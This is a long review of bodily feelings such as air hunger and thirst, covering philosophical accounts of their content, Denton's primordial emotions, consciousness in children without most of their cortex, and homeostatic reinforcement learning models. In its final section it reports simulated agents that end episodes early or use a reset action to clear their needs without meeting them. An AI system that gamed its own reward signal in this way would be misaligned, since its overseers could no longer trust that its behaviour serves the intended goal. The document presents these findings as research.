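The experiment can't show whether such a command would motivate anyone without the panic. To test that, researchers would need someone who felt a strong urge to breathe but no fear. The review *Air Hunger* describes the feeling as an alert and says that anxiety, frustration and fear motivate people to act on it. That is close to indicativism with an emotion added, though the review wasn't addressing the philosophical question.

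### Why does breathing come first?

Klein and Martínez explain the intensity of a feeling by how its command ranks outcomes. A mild command to breathe might rank taking a breath above not taking one, if nothing else is at stake. An intense one would rank almost any outcome in which the person breathes above almost any in which they don't, even if breathing means losing a bet or spilling a drink.

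Martínez's weights show how this could end a breath-hold. Suppose a girl has bet her brother that she can stay under water longer than him, and her wish to win has a weight of 0.5. At first her air hunger has a weight of 0.1, so she stays down. That weight rises as carbon dioxide builds up, and when it passes 0.5 she comes up. On this account, she still wants to win as much as ever when she comes up, so she hasn't lost her resolve.

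Rats may also feel air hunger. *Air Hunger* describes an experiment by Niel and Weary in which rats could enter a chamber to get food, but avoided it once carbon dioxide rose above 10 per cent. They might have disliked the gas for another reason, such as irritation in the nose, so this isn't clear evidence of air hunger.

We can use the weights to describe how air hunger wins, but not to explain why it should win so often. Kononova points out that a lack of water can kill a person in a few days and a lack of oxygen in a few minutes. This suggests that we should distinguish a feeling's strength from its urgency. Someone who has fasted for a day may be very hungry but can safely wait until tomorrow to eat, while a swimmer who has just gone under may feel only a slight urge to breathe but will have to act on it soon.

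A single weight can't represent both strength and urgency. Klein and Martínez could represent urgency by having the command rank earlier breaths above later ones, as "the more the better" ranks larger donations above smaller ones. Air hunger would then be a command to breathe within a very short time.

How urgent air hunger feels can be a bad guide to how soon a person needs to breathe, though. The paralysed volunteers felt severe air hunger even though they had plenty of oxygen and only slightly raised carbon dioxide, while a diver who is about to black out may feel very little. If indicativists say the feeling reports how much time is left, they have to count these cases as errors, whereas imperativists can say that the command was badly timed.

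A more serious difficulty is that equally intense feelings don't seem to have equal power over people. Virginia Tech cites comparisons in which people found air hunger much more threatening and worrying than equally intense pain. If intensity were just the rank of a command, the two feelings should have the same priority. Klein and Martínez could reply that people are bad at comparing the intensity of such different feelings, which may be true. Otherwise they would have to accept that something besides intensity, probably fear, makes air hunger so hard to resist.

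### Treating the sensation or the distress

If fear adds to the power of air hunger, treatment might be able to reduce one without the other. Researchers already measure the two separately. *Stimulus‐dependent sex differences in dyspnoea* (2026) explains that the sensory side of breathlessness includes its quality and intensity, and the affective side includes its unpleasantness and the emotions it causes.

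Doctors often give morphine or similar drugs to breathless patients, although researchers dispute how well this works. Morphine might weaken air hunger itself, either directly or by reducing the brainstem's drive to breathe. Or it might leave the feeling just as strong but make patients mind it less. This last possibility would count against the view that the intensity of a command determines how much it motivates people.

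In a 2011 laboratory experiment, morphine greatly reduced the discomfort of air hunger. In an earlier experiment, a different opioid did not reduce the discomfort of people breathing against a heavy resistance. *Air Hunger* treats this contrast as further evidence that air hunger and effort are distinct. Harvard research described by Virginia Tech suggests that morphine reduces both the sensation of air hunger and the distress. It seems to do so without relying on a reduced drive to breathe.

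Other treatments may act more selectively on distress. *Rethinking dyspnea in pulmonary rehabilitation* (2026) suggests that changing how threatening patients expect breathlessness to be may reduce their distress more than it reduces the intensity of the sensation. The review adds that trials can miss such effects if researchers ask patients only about "shortness of breath".

Many patients with lung disease avoid exertion because it makes them short of air. They take the lift instead of the stairs, become less fit, and then get breathless more easily. Suppose treatment makes one of these patients less afraid, and she starts using the stairs again even though she rates her air hunger as highly as before. An imperativist can say that the command to get more air is as strong as ever, but fear no longer adds to its effect. That is a reasonable description, but it means that fear, as well as the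 command, had been keeping her off the stairs.

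## Primordial emotions: the proposal that consciousness began with bodily needs

Air hunger is one of the clearest examples of what the physiologist Derek Denton called a primordial emotion, the felt part of an instinct that keeps the body in balance. In *The Primordial Emotions* (2006), Denton argued that these feelings were the first conscious states to evolve. His list also includes thirst, hunger, pain, hunger for particular minerals, sexual arousal and the need for sleep after severe deprivation.

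Denton and colleagues divide a primordial emotion into a specific sensation, which becomes overpowering when severe, and a compelling intention to do whatever will relieve it. The intention is as specific as the sensation, so severe thirst makes an animal intend to drink, not to eat or mate.

Fear and anger differ from the primordial emotions because they usually start with the eyes, ears or nose, and depend on what the animal makes of its situation. A rabbit has to notice a fox before it can fear it, but sensors inside the rabbit's body can make it thirsty whatever is happening around it. Denton and colleagues picture emotions as a pyramid, with the primordial ones at the base, fear, anger and love in the middle, and delight in great art or music at the top. They admit that any such division is partly arbitrary. Fear and anger also rely on inherited wiring, since electrically stimulating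 a cat's hypothalamus can make the cat hiss, spit and attack.

### From reflex to feeling

The evolutionary account begins with an animal whose lower brain already corrects its internal state by reflex. As vertebrates evolved, the front of the brain grew and came to include the hippocampus, the insula and the cingulate cortex. Denton and colleagues propose that these newer regions connected with the old reflex centres and with the reticular activating system, a brainstem network that keeps an animal awake, and that together they produced a first, dim awareness of a threat to the animal's life.

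Thirst shows why feeling a bodily need might have been useful. Denton and colleagues suggest that fish in salt water may drink purely by reflex. Vertebrates that moved from rivers and swamps onto dry land had to look for water. An animal getting dehydrated in the heat might have to remember a distant water hole, plan to go there, and keep walking until it arrived.

Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, similarly points out that people breathe without noticing it as long as their blood gases stay within normal limits. They feel that they are suffocating only when the gases go outside those limits, at which point they may need to clear a blocked airway or climb out of a pit full of carbon dioxide.

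These examples explain why an animal would need flexible behaviour where reflexes fail. They do less to explain why flexible behaviour has to feel like anything, since an animal might rank its needs and remember water holes without conscious experience. They also do not show that consciousness began with bodily needs, because predators threaten life too, and escaping them also takes flexibility.

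Brain scans don't show which kind of emotion came first either. Thirst and air hunger activate evolutionarily old parts of the brain, which Denton and colleagues count as evidence for their theory. But they also cite scans by Antonio Damasio's team that showed strong activity in old regions when people recalled emotions of the other kind.

### Watching a feeling disappear

Denton's main method for finding the brain activity behind a feeling relies on how quickly relief comes. A thirsty herbivore can drink enough in two to five minutes to replace a water loss of 2 to 5 per cent of its body weight, then leave the water hole before a predator turns up. Animals that could do this were more likely to have offspring.

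Quick relief also helps researchers interpret brain activity. In the thirst scans, activity in area 32 of the cingulate cortex stopped as soon as people drank, so it can't just reflect the state of the blood, which changes later. The same method should work for air hunger, which two or three deep breaths can relieve, and for salt hunger, which disappears when an animal drinks salt solution for three or four minutes.

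This is a clever way to narrow the search, but drinking stops more than the feeling of thirst. The person also stops planning to drink and paying attention to a dry mouth, and, as Denton and colleagues acknowledge, the body stops releasing vasopressin. The brain activity behind any of these would disappear along with the thirst.

Denton and colleagues considered two ways drinking might switch thirst off. It might inhibit the cortex while the detectors deep in the brain kept signalling, or it might stop the detectors' signals from getting out. Later experiments on mice support the second, because they found thirst neurons that go quiet at a mouse's first lick. If human brains work the same way, some activity in the hypothalamus stops as quickly as the feeling of thirst does, so timing alone can't show which activity is conscious.

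A better test would be to switch area 32 on or off. Robinson and Mishkin came close to this in 1968, when they found that electrical stimulation of the anterior cingulate region made monkeys drink. But the monkeys drank two to five minutes later, which left time for other parts of the brain to get involved.

Area 32 is also part of the cortex. If people can't feel thirst without it, then an animal with only a brainstem can't feel thirst. Denton can accept this, because on his account feeling began when the brainstem joined with older parts of the cortex. Merker goes further, arguing that the upper brainstem can support consciousness without any cortex.

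### Children born without most of their cortex

Merker's most striking evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly. In this condition, fluid replaces most of the cortex before birth, often after a stroke in the womb. Doctors have routinely classified these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware.

In 1999, Alan Shewmon and colleagues reported on four such children they had assessed at home. The children could tell familiar people and places from unfamiliar ones, had musical preferences, could learn associations, and showed emotions that suited the situation. Shewmon's team concluded that all four were conscious.

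Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their messages, and spent a week with five of the families. He saw children smile and laugh, and saw them arch their backs and cry when they disliked something. Some could make a noise by kicking trinkets hung in a special frame, and seemed pleased when they did.

Nearly all these children have some cortex left. The review *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* raises the possibility that a remnant of the frontal lobe produces their awareness. Merker replies that the remnants don't match what the children can do. The visual cortex at the back of the brain often survives in part, but the children tend to see badly. The auditory cortex hardly ever survives, but most of them hear well.

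That argument is good for hearing but weaker for thirst or hunger. Merker mentions that cortex along the midline of the brain, extending into the frontal lobe, is sometimes spared, and the cingulate cortex lies on the midline. A child could therefore have lost almost everything except the region Denton identified in his scans. The neurologist Eduard Gamper described a clearer case in 1926, a girl whose post-mortem showed no brain tissue above the thalamus. She smiled as other children do, although a smile is less convincing than the range of behaviour Merker saw.

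*Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) reports a survey of 108 carers. When asked whether their child could call for attention, two-thirds of those who answered said yes. Fifty-five described when the child did this. Of these, 17 mentioned bodily needs such as being hungry, wet or tired, and more mentioned wanting company. The carers came from a support group and were describing their own children, so they may have overstated what the children could do. But they readily said no to other questions where a yes would have been flattering, such as whether the child gave hugs or kisses.

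Ninety-six per cent of them said that their child felt pain, mostly because the child cried. But 91 per cent had never seen the child turn to, touch or rub the part that hurt. If pain is an order to protect a particular part of the body, as imperativism holds, we might expect some response directed at that part.

Most of the children have severe motor disabilities, which may be the whole explanation. However, 86 per cent of carers said their child turned towards sounds, so many of the children can direct a movement at something. Perhaps the brainstem is enough to make pain unpleasant, but a child needs cortex to feel where the pain is. If so, Barlassina and Hayward's command "Less of me!" would fit these children's pain better than "Protect there!"

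### A hungry cat and a thirsty child

Experimenters can remove the cortex more completely in animals. In 1937, Philip Bard and David Rioch described four cats that had lost all or nearly all of it. They observed one for more than two years. When they put fish near her, she sniffed, licked and moved about with her head close to the floor. She did this most when she had gone without food for some time, and not at all after a large meal. But she couldn't tell where the smell came from, and she reached the food only by chance unless it was directly in front of her.

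The cat's need for food clearly affected how she responded to its smell. But Denton and colleagues note that the study reported no intentional search for food or drink, so by their definition it is evidence of at most half of a primordial emotion. Rats without a cortex do better. According to Merker, they eat, swim, play and mate, and a casual visitor to the laboratory would not notice anything wrong with them.

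Nobody recorded the cat's drinking. To study thirst, Merker and Denton began asking parents whether children with hydranencephaly became agitated when a drink was late and calmed down once they had it. Denton and colleagues warn that even children who do this might not feel thirst. The sensors that detect concentrated blood could directly activate the brainstem's arousal system, making a child restless without any feeling of needing water.

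They add that if the agitation ended as soon as the child drank, this would at least suggest a felt need, because little of the water would have reached the blood by then. The mouse experiments weaken this reply, because any unfelt arousal that thirst neurons cause could end just as quickly. A better test would be to offer a restless child water on some occasions and food or a cuddle on others. If water alone calmed the child, the state would at least be specific to thirst, though it might still not be conscious.

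Critics doubted that Merker was describing the right kind of consciousness. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that neither these children nor rats without a cortex do anything that seems to require reflective consciousness, the awareness of one's own thoughts. Merker can agree, because he counts any experience as conscious, however simple. *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (Coenen, 2007) raises a harder problem. It accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but distinguishes wakefulness from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it is like to be in a state.

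The Brains Blog's *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* suggests checking whether the children's sleep has phases like REM sleep, when people dream vividly, and non-REM sleep. This would be easy, but the brainstem helps produce REM sleep in everyone, so finding REM sleep wouldn't show that the children dream.

### Sensing, moving or seeing

Bud Craig's homeostatic emotions are much the same group of feelings as Denton's primordial emotions. On his account, thin nerve fibres carry information about the body's condition to lamina I, the outermost layer of grey matter in the spinal cord. From there, signals travel to the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem, which combines them with signals from the internal organs. They also travel through the thalamus to the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Craig argues that because these two regions become active together, a person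 has a sensation and a motivation at the same time.

Craig gives the insula a central role in feeling and in the sense of self. Solms and Panksepp dispute this in *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* (2012), citing a patient whom Damasio interviewed after an infection had destroyed the insula on both sides. The patient still had a sense of self. When Damasio suggested that the patient's mind belonged to somebody else, the patient asked when the brain transplant had taken place. The case is strong evidence that people can be self-aware without an insula, but weaker evidence about bodily feelings, because the questions Solms and Panksepp quote aren't about hunger, thirst or pain.

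Jaak Panksepp agreed with Denton that consciousness began low in the brain, but he thought it grew out of systems for movement. In his view, midbrain circuits that organise action gave animals their first sense of being a self. His *The neuroevolutionary sources of mind* reports that when electrical stimulation below the cortex makes an animal behave emotionally, the animal also treats the stimulation as a reward or a punishment. People who receive such stimulation report changes in how they feel. This shows that lower regions can set off feelings, but if the cortex is intact, the signal may have to reach it before the subject feels anything.

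Denton and colleagues object that the sensation generally comes first and causes the action. They point to locked-in syndrome, in which brainstem damage leaves people fully conscious but almost unable to move. These patients, like the paralysed volunteers who felt air hunger, show that consciousness doesn't depend on being able to move. But Panksepp's theory is about the circuits that organise movement, and these could still be active in someone whose muscles no longer receive their signals.

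Gerald Edelman's theory started with perception of the outside world. He thought an animal became conscious when its brain could "create a scene". The brain first sorts what the animal sees, hears and smells into categories. Two-way connections then link these categories with memories of what has been good or bad for the animal. Edelman and Giulio Tononi suggested that these connections appeared at roughly the time when reptiles gave rise to mammals and to birds. Vertebrates had moved onto land long before then, so on this account animals could have sought water for a very long time before they were conscious of anything.

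Denton's thirsty animal seems to need some of what Edelman describes in order to recognise the water hole, but it doesn't follow that it needs a scene to feel thirsty. Merker's theory combines the two ideas. He thinks consciousness exists to bring together what the animal needs, what is around it and what it can do, and that the upper brainstem does this in a simple form.

Other current theories set much stricter requirements for consciousness. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene developed, many specialised processes run unconsciously in the brain, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. Proponents usually attribute this broadcasting to a network in the frontal and parietal cortex. On this view, a shortage of water could affect an animal's hormones and behaviour for some time before the animal felt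 thirsty.

Joseph LeDoux defends a higher-order theory, on which a state is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as being in that state. A review of his book *The Four Realms of Existence* notes that he describes the circuits connecting the brain and the internal organs without mentioning feelings of hunger or thirst. On his view, Bard and Rioch's cat could have had everything that makes an animal eat and still have felt nothing, so her behaviour can't refute his theory.

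### Solms and Damasio

Mark Solms and Antonio Damasio are now the most active defenders of the idea that consciousness began with bodily feeling. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms (2019) argues that researchers chose the wrong example when they studied vision, because people can see and learn without being aware of it. But "who ever heard of an unconscious feeling", he asks? He concludes that feeling is the most basic form of consciousness and that it comes from an extended form of homeostasis in the upper brainstem. On his theory, uncertainty about how to meet a need feels bad as it rises and good as it falls.

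He also argues from brain damage. If consciousness were located in the cortex, removing the cortex should abolish it, but it doesn't seem to, whereas very small injuries near the parabrachial nuclei cause coma. Christof Koch replies that these parts of the brainstem enable consciousness without providing its contents, so damaging them could cause coma even if the contents arise elsewhere.

Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, try to answer this by separating being awake from feeling. They assign wakefulness to the arousal system and feeling to the periaqueductal gray, a column of cells around a fluid-filled channel in the midbrain. Damage to the periaqueductal gray alone can leave an animal awake but with a blank stare and no emotional expression. If this region only kept the brain awake, we would expect the animal to fall asleep. But the damage might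 stop the animal from expressing feelings without removing the feelings themselves. Sal-Sarria and colleagues also point out that the arousal system and periaqueductal gray mature early in pregnancy, so a simple kind of feeling may be possible in the last three months before birth.

According to Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio has linked consciousness with hunger and pain since the early 1990s. His 2026 book, *Natural Intelligence and the Logic of Consciousness*, makes homeostatic feelings the foundation of consciousness. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, propose a physical basis for these feelings. Most nerve fibres that carry signals from the internal organs have little or no myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals elsewhere. Chemicals around these fibres can therefore affect them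 along their whole length, just as the blood acts directly on the subfornical organ. As a result, signals from the body and the nervous system mix continuously, and Singer and Damasio think this mixing produces feelings.

Their account explains how the brain could track the body smoothly and efficiently, but not why the tracking should be felt. They argue that a feeling could not guide an animal's responses unless the animal was conscious of it. Yet the same sensors help to control the kidneys, and nobody is conscious of that. Solms and Damasio would probably answer that controlling the kidneys doesn't involve choices such as whether to drink or run from a lion. That answer repeats Denton's argument from flexible behaviour and has the same gap.

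### Is a compelling intention a command?

Denton's "compelling intention" sounds like a command, and like a command it can be fulfilled but can't be true or false. But thirst doesn't always bring an intention to drink. A patient with dropsy who has decided not to drink still has the urge. Denton's theory therefore works better if the second part of a primordial emotion is an urge rather than an intention.

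Even so, Denton and imperativists disagree about how the urge relates to the sensation. Denton and colleagues describe thirst as a sensation "signalling that the body was desiccating", which then causes the intention to find water. On this view, the sensation is a report and the urge is its effect, much as in Armstrong's account of itch. For a pure imperativist, the sensation is itself the order "Drink!", and any intention to drink is the person's response. Singer and Damasio are closer to Denton here, because they say that homeostatic feelings "describe" the body's internal state.

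If bodily feelings were the first conscious states, they may have been both reports and commands, since Millikan thought the most basic representations were "pushmi-pullyu" ones, which both describe a situation and direct a response to it. Craig's view that sensation and motivation arise together fits this well, though two brain regions could be active at the same time and still have separate functions.

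Researchers could compare Denton's view with imperativism by repeating the salt infusions that made Denton's volunteers thirsty, and asking people to press one button when they first notice the sensation and another when they first want to drink. The results would support Denton if the sensation regularly came first, with no urge at all, and would favour imperativism or Craig if the two always came together. They might not be decisive, because people could easily miss a faint urge, and an imperativist could treat an early dry mouth as a separate feeling.

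Finding people who have the sensation without the urge would not decide between Denton's view and Klein's, because both allow for such people. For Denton, the sensation causes the urge, and a cause can occur without its usual effect. Klein can say that these people have stopped caring about their bodies, which is how he explains pain asymbolia. He would find it harder to explain someone whose thirst felt exactly as it always had but no longer seemed to call for drinking rather than eating. On his view, the order "Drink!" is what makes the feeling thirst, so the feeling could not stay the same without it.

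A drug could provide a more practical test. Suppose it made thirsty people less willing to work for water, but they rated their thirst as just as intense and, when hungry, worked as hard as ever for food. Klein could not explain this as a general loss of care for the body, and on his and Martínez's account of intensity, a weaker command should feel less intense. Denton could say that the drug had weakened the link between thirst and the urge to drink. Pain asymbolia may already be such a case. If Kononova is right that hunger and thirst still motivate people with the condition normally, only the link between pain and its urge has been broken.

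## A simulated rat that learns to keep its body in balance

According to Denton, thirst begins with a sensation that signals a shortage of water, and that sensation causes an urge to drink. It is hard to tell where the sensation ends and the urge begins in a living animal. But to simulate an animal, someone had to write down the steps between the shortage and drinking, so we can check whether any of them is a command.

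Many such simulations use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and gets a number called a reward after each one. The agent gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. The programmer usually decides in advance what earns a reward, such as winning a point in a game.

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) compute an agent's reward from its internal state. Their model is a mathematical version of the psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 drive-reduction theory, which holds that food is rewarding because it reduces a need.

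### What a drink is worth

The agent has a list of internal quantities, H, such as its levels of food and water. Each quantity hᵢ has a set point hᵢ*. The drive D measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

To work it out, take each quantity's distance from its set point, raise it to the power n, add up the results, and take the m-th root of the total. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, the reward is the fall in drive:

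r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose m is 2, n is 4, and the agent is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. D is then √(3⁴ + 4⁴), or 18.36. One unit of water lowers D to 12.73, a reward of 5.63, while one unit of food lowers it only to 16.49, a reward of 1.87. An agent that has learned what food and water do will therefore drink.

The same drink earns different amounts in different states:

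| Food deficit | Water deficit | D before the drink | D after the drink | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 18.36 | 12.73 | 5.63 |
| 3 | 2 | 9.85 | 9.06 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1 | 9.06 | 9.00 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.06 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 4 | 39.40 | 37.11 | 2.29 |

A drink becomes less rewarding as the water deficit shrinks, and its reward turns negative once the deficit has gone. It is also less rewarding for a very hungry agent, as the last row shows. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in animals. Hungrier rats keep working for food when it takes more effort to get, and a shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

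These effects depend on n being larger than m, and m larger than 1. If both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance, as Keramati and Gutkin correctly state in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, the 2011 version of the model. (The 2014 paper says this happens when both are 1, which seems to be a slip.) With straight-line distance and water as the only need, a drink would earn a reward of 1 however thirsty the agent was.

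The same condition makes the agent cautious. If water is the only need, and m = 2 and n = 4, D is the square of the deficit. An agent 4 units short gets a reward of 12 from a guaranteed 2 units of water, but an average reward of only 8 from a coin toss between 4 units and nothing.

### Does seeking reward keep the body in balance?

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent collecting as much of this reward as possible also keeps its total deviation from the set points as small as possible. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future, so that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a number γ below 1. If the agent ends at its set point, the rewards add up to

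total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total deviation

where D₀ is the starting drive and the total deviation is the sum of the later drives, discounted in the same way. Since D₀ is fixed, the agent can increase its reward only by reducing the deviation.

The next table compares three ways an agent can make up a water deficit of 4. D is again the square of the deficit.

| Water deficit at each step | Rewards | Total without discounting | Total with γ = 0.9 |
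|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 12, 4 | 16 | 15.6 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 7, 5, 4 | 16 | 14.74 |
| 4, 5, 0 | −9, 25 | 16 | 13.5 |

Without discounting, the agent has no reason to avoid the third route, on which it gets thirstier before it drinks. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay healthy. That conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent penalized at every step for its current drive would prefer the first route even without discounting. Rewarding the change may still have practical advantages. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, 2021) compared several definitions in agents that controlled their own movements and found that rewarding the fall in drive worked best.

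Animals don't always end up at their set points, and some die. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives a version of the sum that covers episodes ending in any state by adding a term for the final drive. That drive counts exactly as much as if the agent had stayed in that state for ever, so an agent that expects its condition to get worse can do better by dying early.

An agent also has to survive long enough to learn. Keramati and Gutkin started a simulated agent 30 units from its set point, with no idea which actions would help. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Early on it moved at random, so it was unlikely to take many steps in the same direction, and each step away from the set point made it less likely to repeat that step. This is only partly reassuring about animals, because the agent's internal state changed only through its own choices,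 whereas a real animal gets thirstier while it learns where to find water.

### Shivering before the cold

Older models of homeostasis, in which a deficit triggers a correction, do not easily explain why animals eat, drink or shiver before a deficit occurs. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, this behaviour follows from the reward.

Suppose a bell signals that the agent's temperature is about to fall by 2 degrees. If the agent does nothing, its deviation will be 0 and then 2, and the squares add up to 4. If it first shivers enough to warm itself by 1 degree, it will be 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, and the squares add up to 2. Warming itself by the full 2 degrees would bring the total back to 4. They prove that the best response is generally half the expected drop, if the agent discounts the future only slightly.

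They compare the model with a 1980 experiment on rats. Alcohol cools a rat's body, and each day the experimenters gave the rats a distinctive signal followed by an injection of alcohol. The rats' temperature fell clearly on the first day, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the rats got the signal but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm themselves in advance.

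The simulated agents developed the same pattern, including the rise when no alcohol came. Keramati and Gutkin did not fit the model to the rats' measurements, and they gave the agents only two options, to warm themselves or do nothing. The simulation therefore shows that the model can learn when to use a response it already has, but not that it can learn how to keep warm.

Anticipation is a problem for the view that an urge must come from the body's current state. When the bell rings, the agent's temperature is exactly right and its drive is zero, but it shivers because it has learned what usually follows the bell.

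Learned behaviour can even move the body further from balance for a while. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives fever as an example. A rise in body temperature is itself a deviation, but it helps to end an infection, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will accept it.

### Milk that nobody tastes

In 1952, Miller and Kessen reported that rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but not for milk that went straight into their stomachs. Food delivered into a vein also motivates animals poorly. Critics used such findings against Hull's theory, because food reduces the need for energy however it enters the body.

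Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates a food's effect on the body from its taste, smell and appearance, and computes the reward from this estimate, because digestion takes hours. The body's state still changes by the food's actual effect. Milk delivered through a tube has no taste, so its estimated effect is zero and the rat gets no reward, although its stomach is filling up. Saccharin's sweetness makes the estimate too high, so the rat gets more reward than the actual effect would produce.

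A 1969 experiment by McFarland separated the two quantities. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and to the stomach in the other. Only the first group learned to peck the yellow key. But when animals got water by both routes, they stopped pecking after the same total amount, however it was divided. The simulated agents behaved in the same way.

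More recent experiments suggest that the estimate doesn't come only from taste, smell and sight. In Zimmerman's mice, water given through a tube quietened the thirst neurons in less than two minutes. Yoshida and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Grove and colleagues in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them. The theory can include gut signals in the estimate, but it then needs another explanation for the rats that would not run for milk.

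Keramati and Gutkin also try to explain why people overeat very tasty food. They add a bonus, T, to the reward for eating it. Suppose food is the only need, each bite provides one unit, the drive D is the square of the distance from the set point, and T is 2. At the set point, another bite raises the drive by 1 but earns the bonus of 2, so the agent still gains 1. It stops one unit above the set point, where the next bite would raise the drive by 3, which is more than the bonus.

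They show that this agent would behave exactly like one whose set point was a unit higher, or one that underestimated its food by a unit. An indicativist could say that the agent overeats in response to a false report, while someone who favours the attraction theory of hunger would say that it simply enjoys the food. How much the agent eats is compatible with either view.

### Neural networks with bodies to look after

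Later researchers replaced the simple learning rules with neural networks, which can handle images, memories and continuous movement. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested an agent that had energy as its only need and three places to look for food. It lost 0.05 units of energy at each step, gained 0.12 from a meal, and died if its energy level got a whole unit away from the set point. The food had a 1 in 100 chance of moving at each step.

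An agent that received only its energy level didn't survive long unless the food stayed in one place. An agent that also received a record of its last action lived much longer, because it could connect a rise in energy with the place it had just tried. Agents that received the reward itself as an input, as well as learning from it, did even better and soon reached the limit of 2,000 steps. Yoshida suggests that conscious pleasure may help people in a similar way, by letting them perceive how good an outcome was.

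*EVAAA* (Lee, 2025) describes a three-dimensional world in which agents must manage four quantities: satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage. According to Howard Digital Brain's detailed notes on the paper, eight human players did nearly perfectly on tests that the agents had not met in training, and far outperformed every algorithm. When the researchers stopped the agents from observing their own four quantities, the agents learned nothing, even though the reward still depended on those quantities. Some agents also learned to end the episode when they couldn't find food, which is roughly what we would expect from the sum for unfinished episodes.

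An agent can also observe a need that doesn't affect its reward. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained an agent that could fetch food and either eat it or carry it to a trapped partner. The simulation stopped if either got too far from its set point. Agents that could tell how hungry the partner was, but whose own drive didn't depend on it, kept the simulation running for an average of 356 steps. A partner that started at its set point and got no food would last about 333 steps.

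Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own. The pair lasted 2,147 steps on average, even though the agent could not observe the partner's hunger and fed it at widely varying times. When the agent could also observe the hunger, the average rose to as much as 2,812. Observing the partner's hunger therefore had no effect until that hunger counted towards the agent's own drive. It then seemed to help the agent time its feeding better.

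An agent's priorities can also depend on how well it senses each need. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026), a simulated agent that sensed its most pressing need more precisely survived about twice as long as one that divided the same total precision evenly among its needs. Klein holds that a bodily feeling's priority is part of its command, but in this simulation, differences in the precision of the agent's sensory reports were enough to set its priorities.

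Metoyer tested what happens when an agent can remove its needs without meeting them. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earned it a reward. It also had three artificial needs, which it could relieve by exploring, picking things up and opening doors. In some runs, it had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

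The agents' choices stayed close to random. They did not settle into resetting their needs over and over, like a person who takes a pill for hunger and forgets to eat. The reward favoured using the reset once or twice and still reaching the goal, but the agents failed to learn this. This may be partly because an agent that often resets its needs by chance has little left to relieve, so it earns almost nothing for picking up the key. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one setting 11 of 20 agents with no artificial needs learned the task, compared with 1 of 20 agents that could reset their needs. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, every agent learned the task.

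### Which part could be a command?

The agent in the worked example has several parts that someone might compare with a feeling of thirst.

| Part of the agent | Value in the example | What kind of content it seems to have |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state, compared with the set points | 3 short of food, 4 short of water | Report on the body |
| Estimated effect of a drink | 1 unit of water | Report about what is coming |
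| Drive | 18.36 | Evaluation of the body's state |
| Reward | 5.63 | Evaluation of an outcome |
| Learned values of actions | Drinking here is better than eating | Ranking of acts |

The internal state is the clearest report because it can be inaccurate. For example, a faulty sensor could show that the agent was 4 units short of water when it was only 1 unit short. The drive is an evaluation because it measures how bad the combined deficits are. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) similarly distinguishes a machine's internal variables, such as energy and heat, from a cost computed from them.

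Neither the state nor the drive specifies what the agent should do. An agent that is 4 units short of water and has no other need has a drive of 16, and so does one that is only short of food by 4 units, though the first should drink and the second should eat. The reward doesn't specify an act either, since it only strengthens whichever act came before it.

An indicativist could try to turn the drive into another report. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it is equivalent to surprise, −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of finding an animal of that species in the state H. A high drive would then be a report that the body is in an unusual state. However, in one of their simulations, Yoshida and Man chose the probabilities to represent how desirable each state was, 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. These figures would not have been wrong even if the agent had spent most of its life hungry,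 so at least in that simulation the drive is still an evaluation.

The agent's learning tends to bring its drive down, so Barlassina and Hayward could say that the drive is the command "Less of me!" That fairly describes how the whole agent works, but the agent reduces its drive because of its learning rule, and a different rule could use the same number to make the agent hungrier. Also, an agent that reset its needs to zero would obey "Less of me!" perfectly without drinking anything.

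Klein argues that hunger and thirst have to be commands so that an animal can rank its needs and plan around a threat such as a lion. The simulated agent is awkward for this argument because it ranks its needs without commands, using a report, an evaluation and a record of what has worked before. The agent does need practice, but Keramati and Gutkin note in their 2011 paper that some of an animal's responses to food or water adjust at once to a need it has never had before. They explain that the animal can directly estimate how much the outcome will reduce its drive, which also requires no command.

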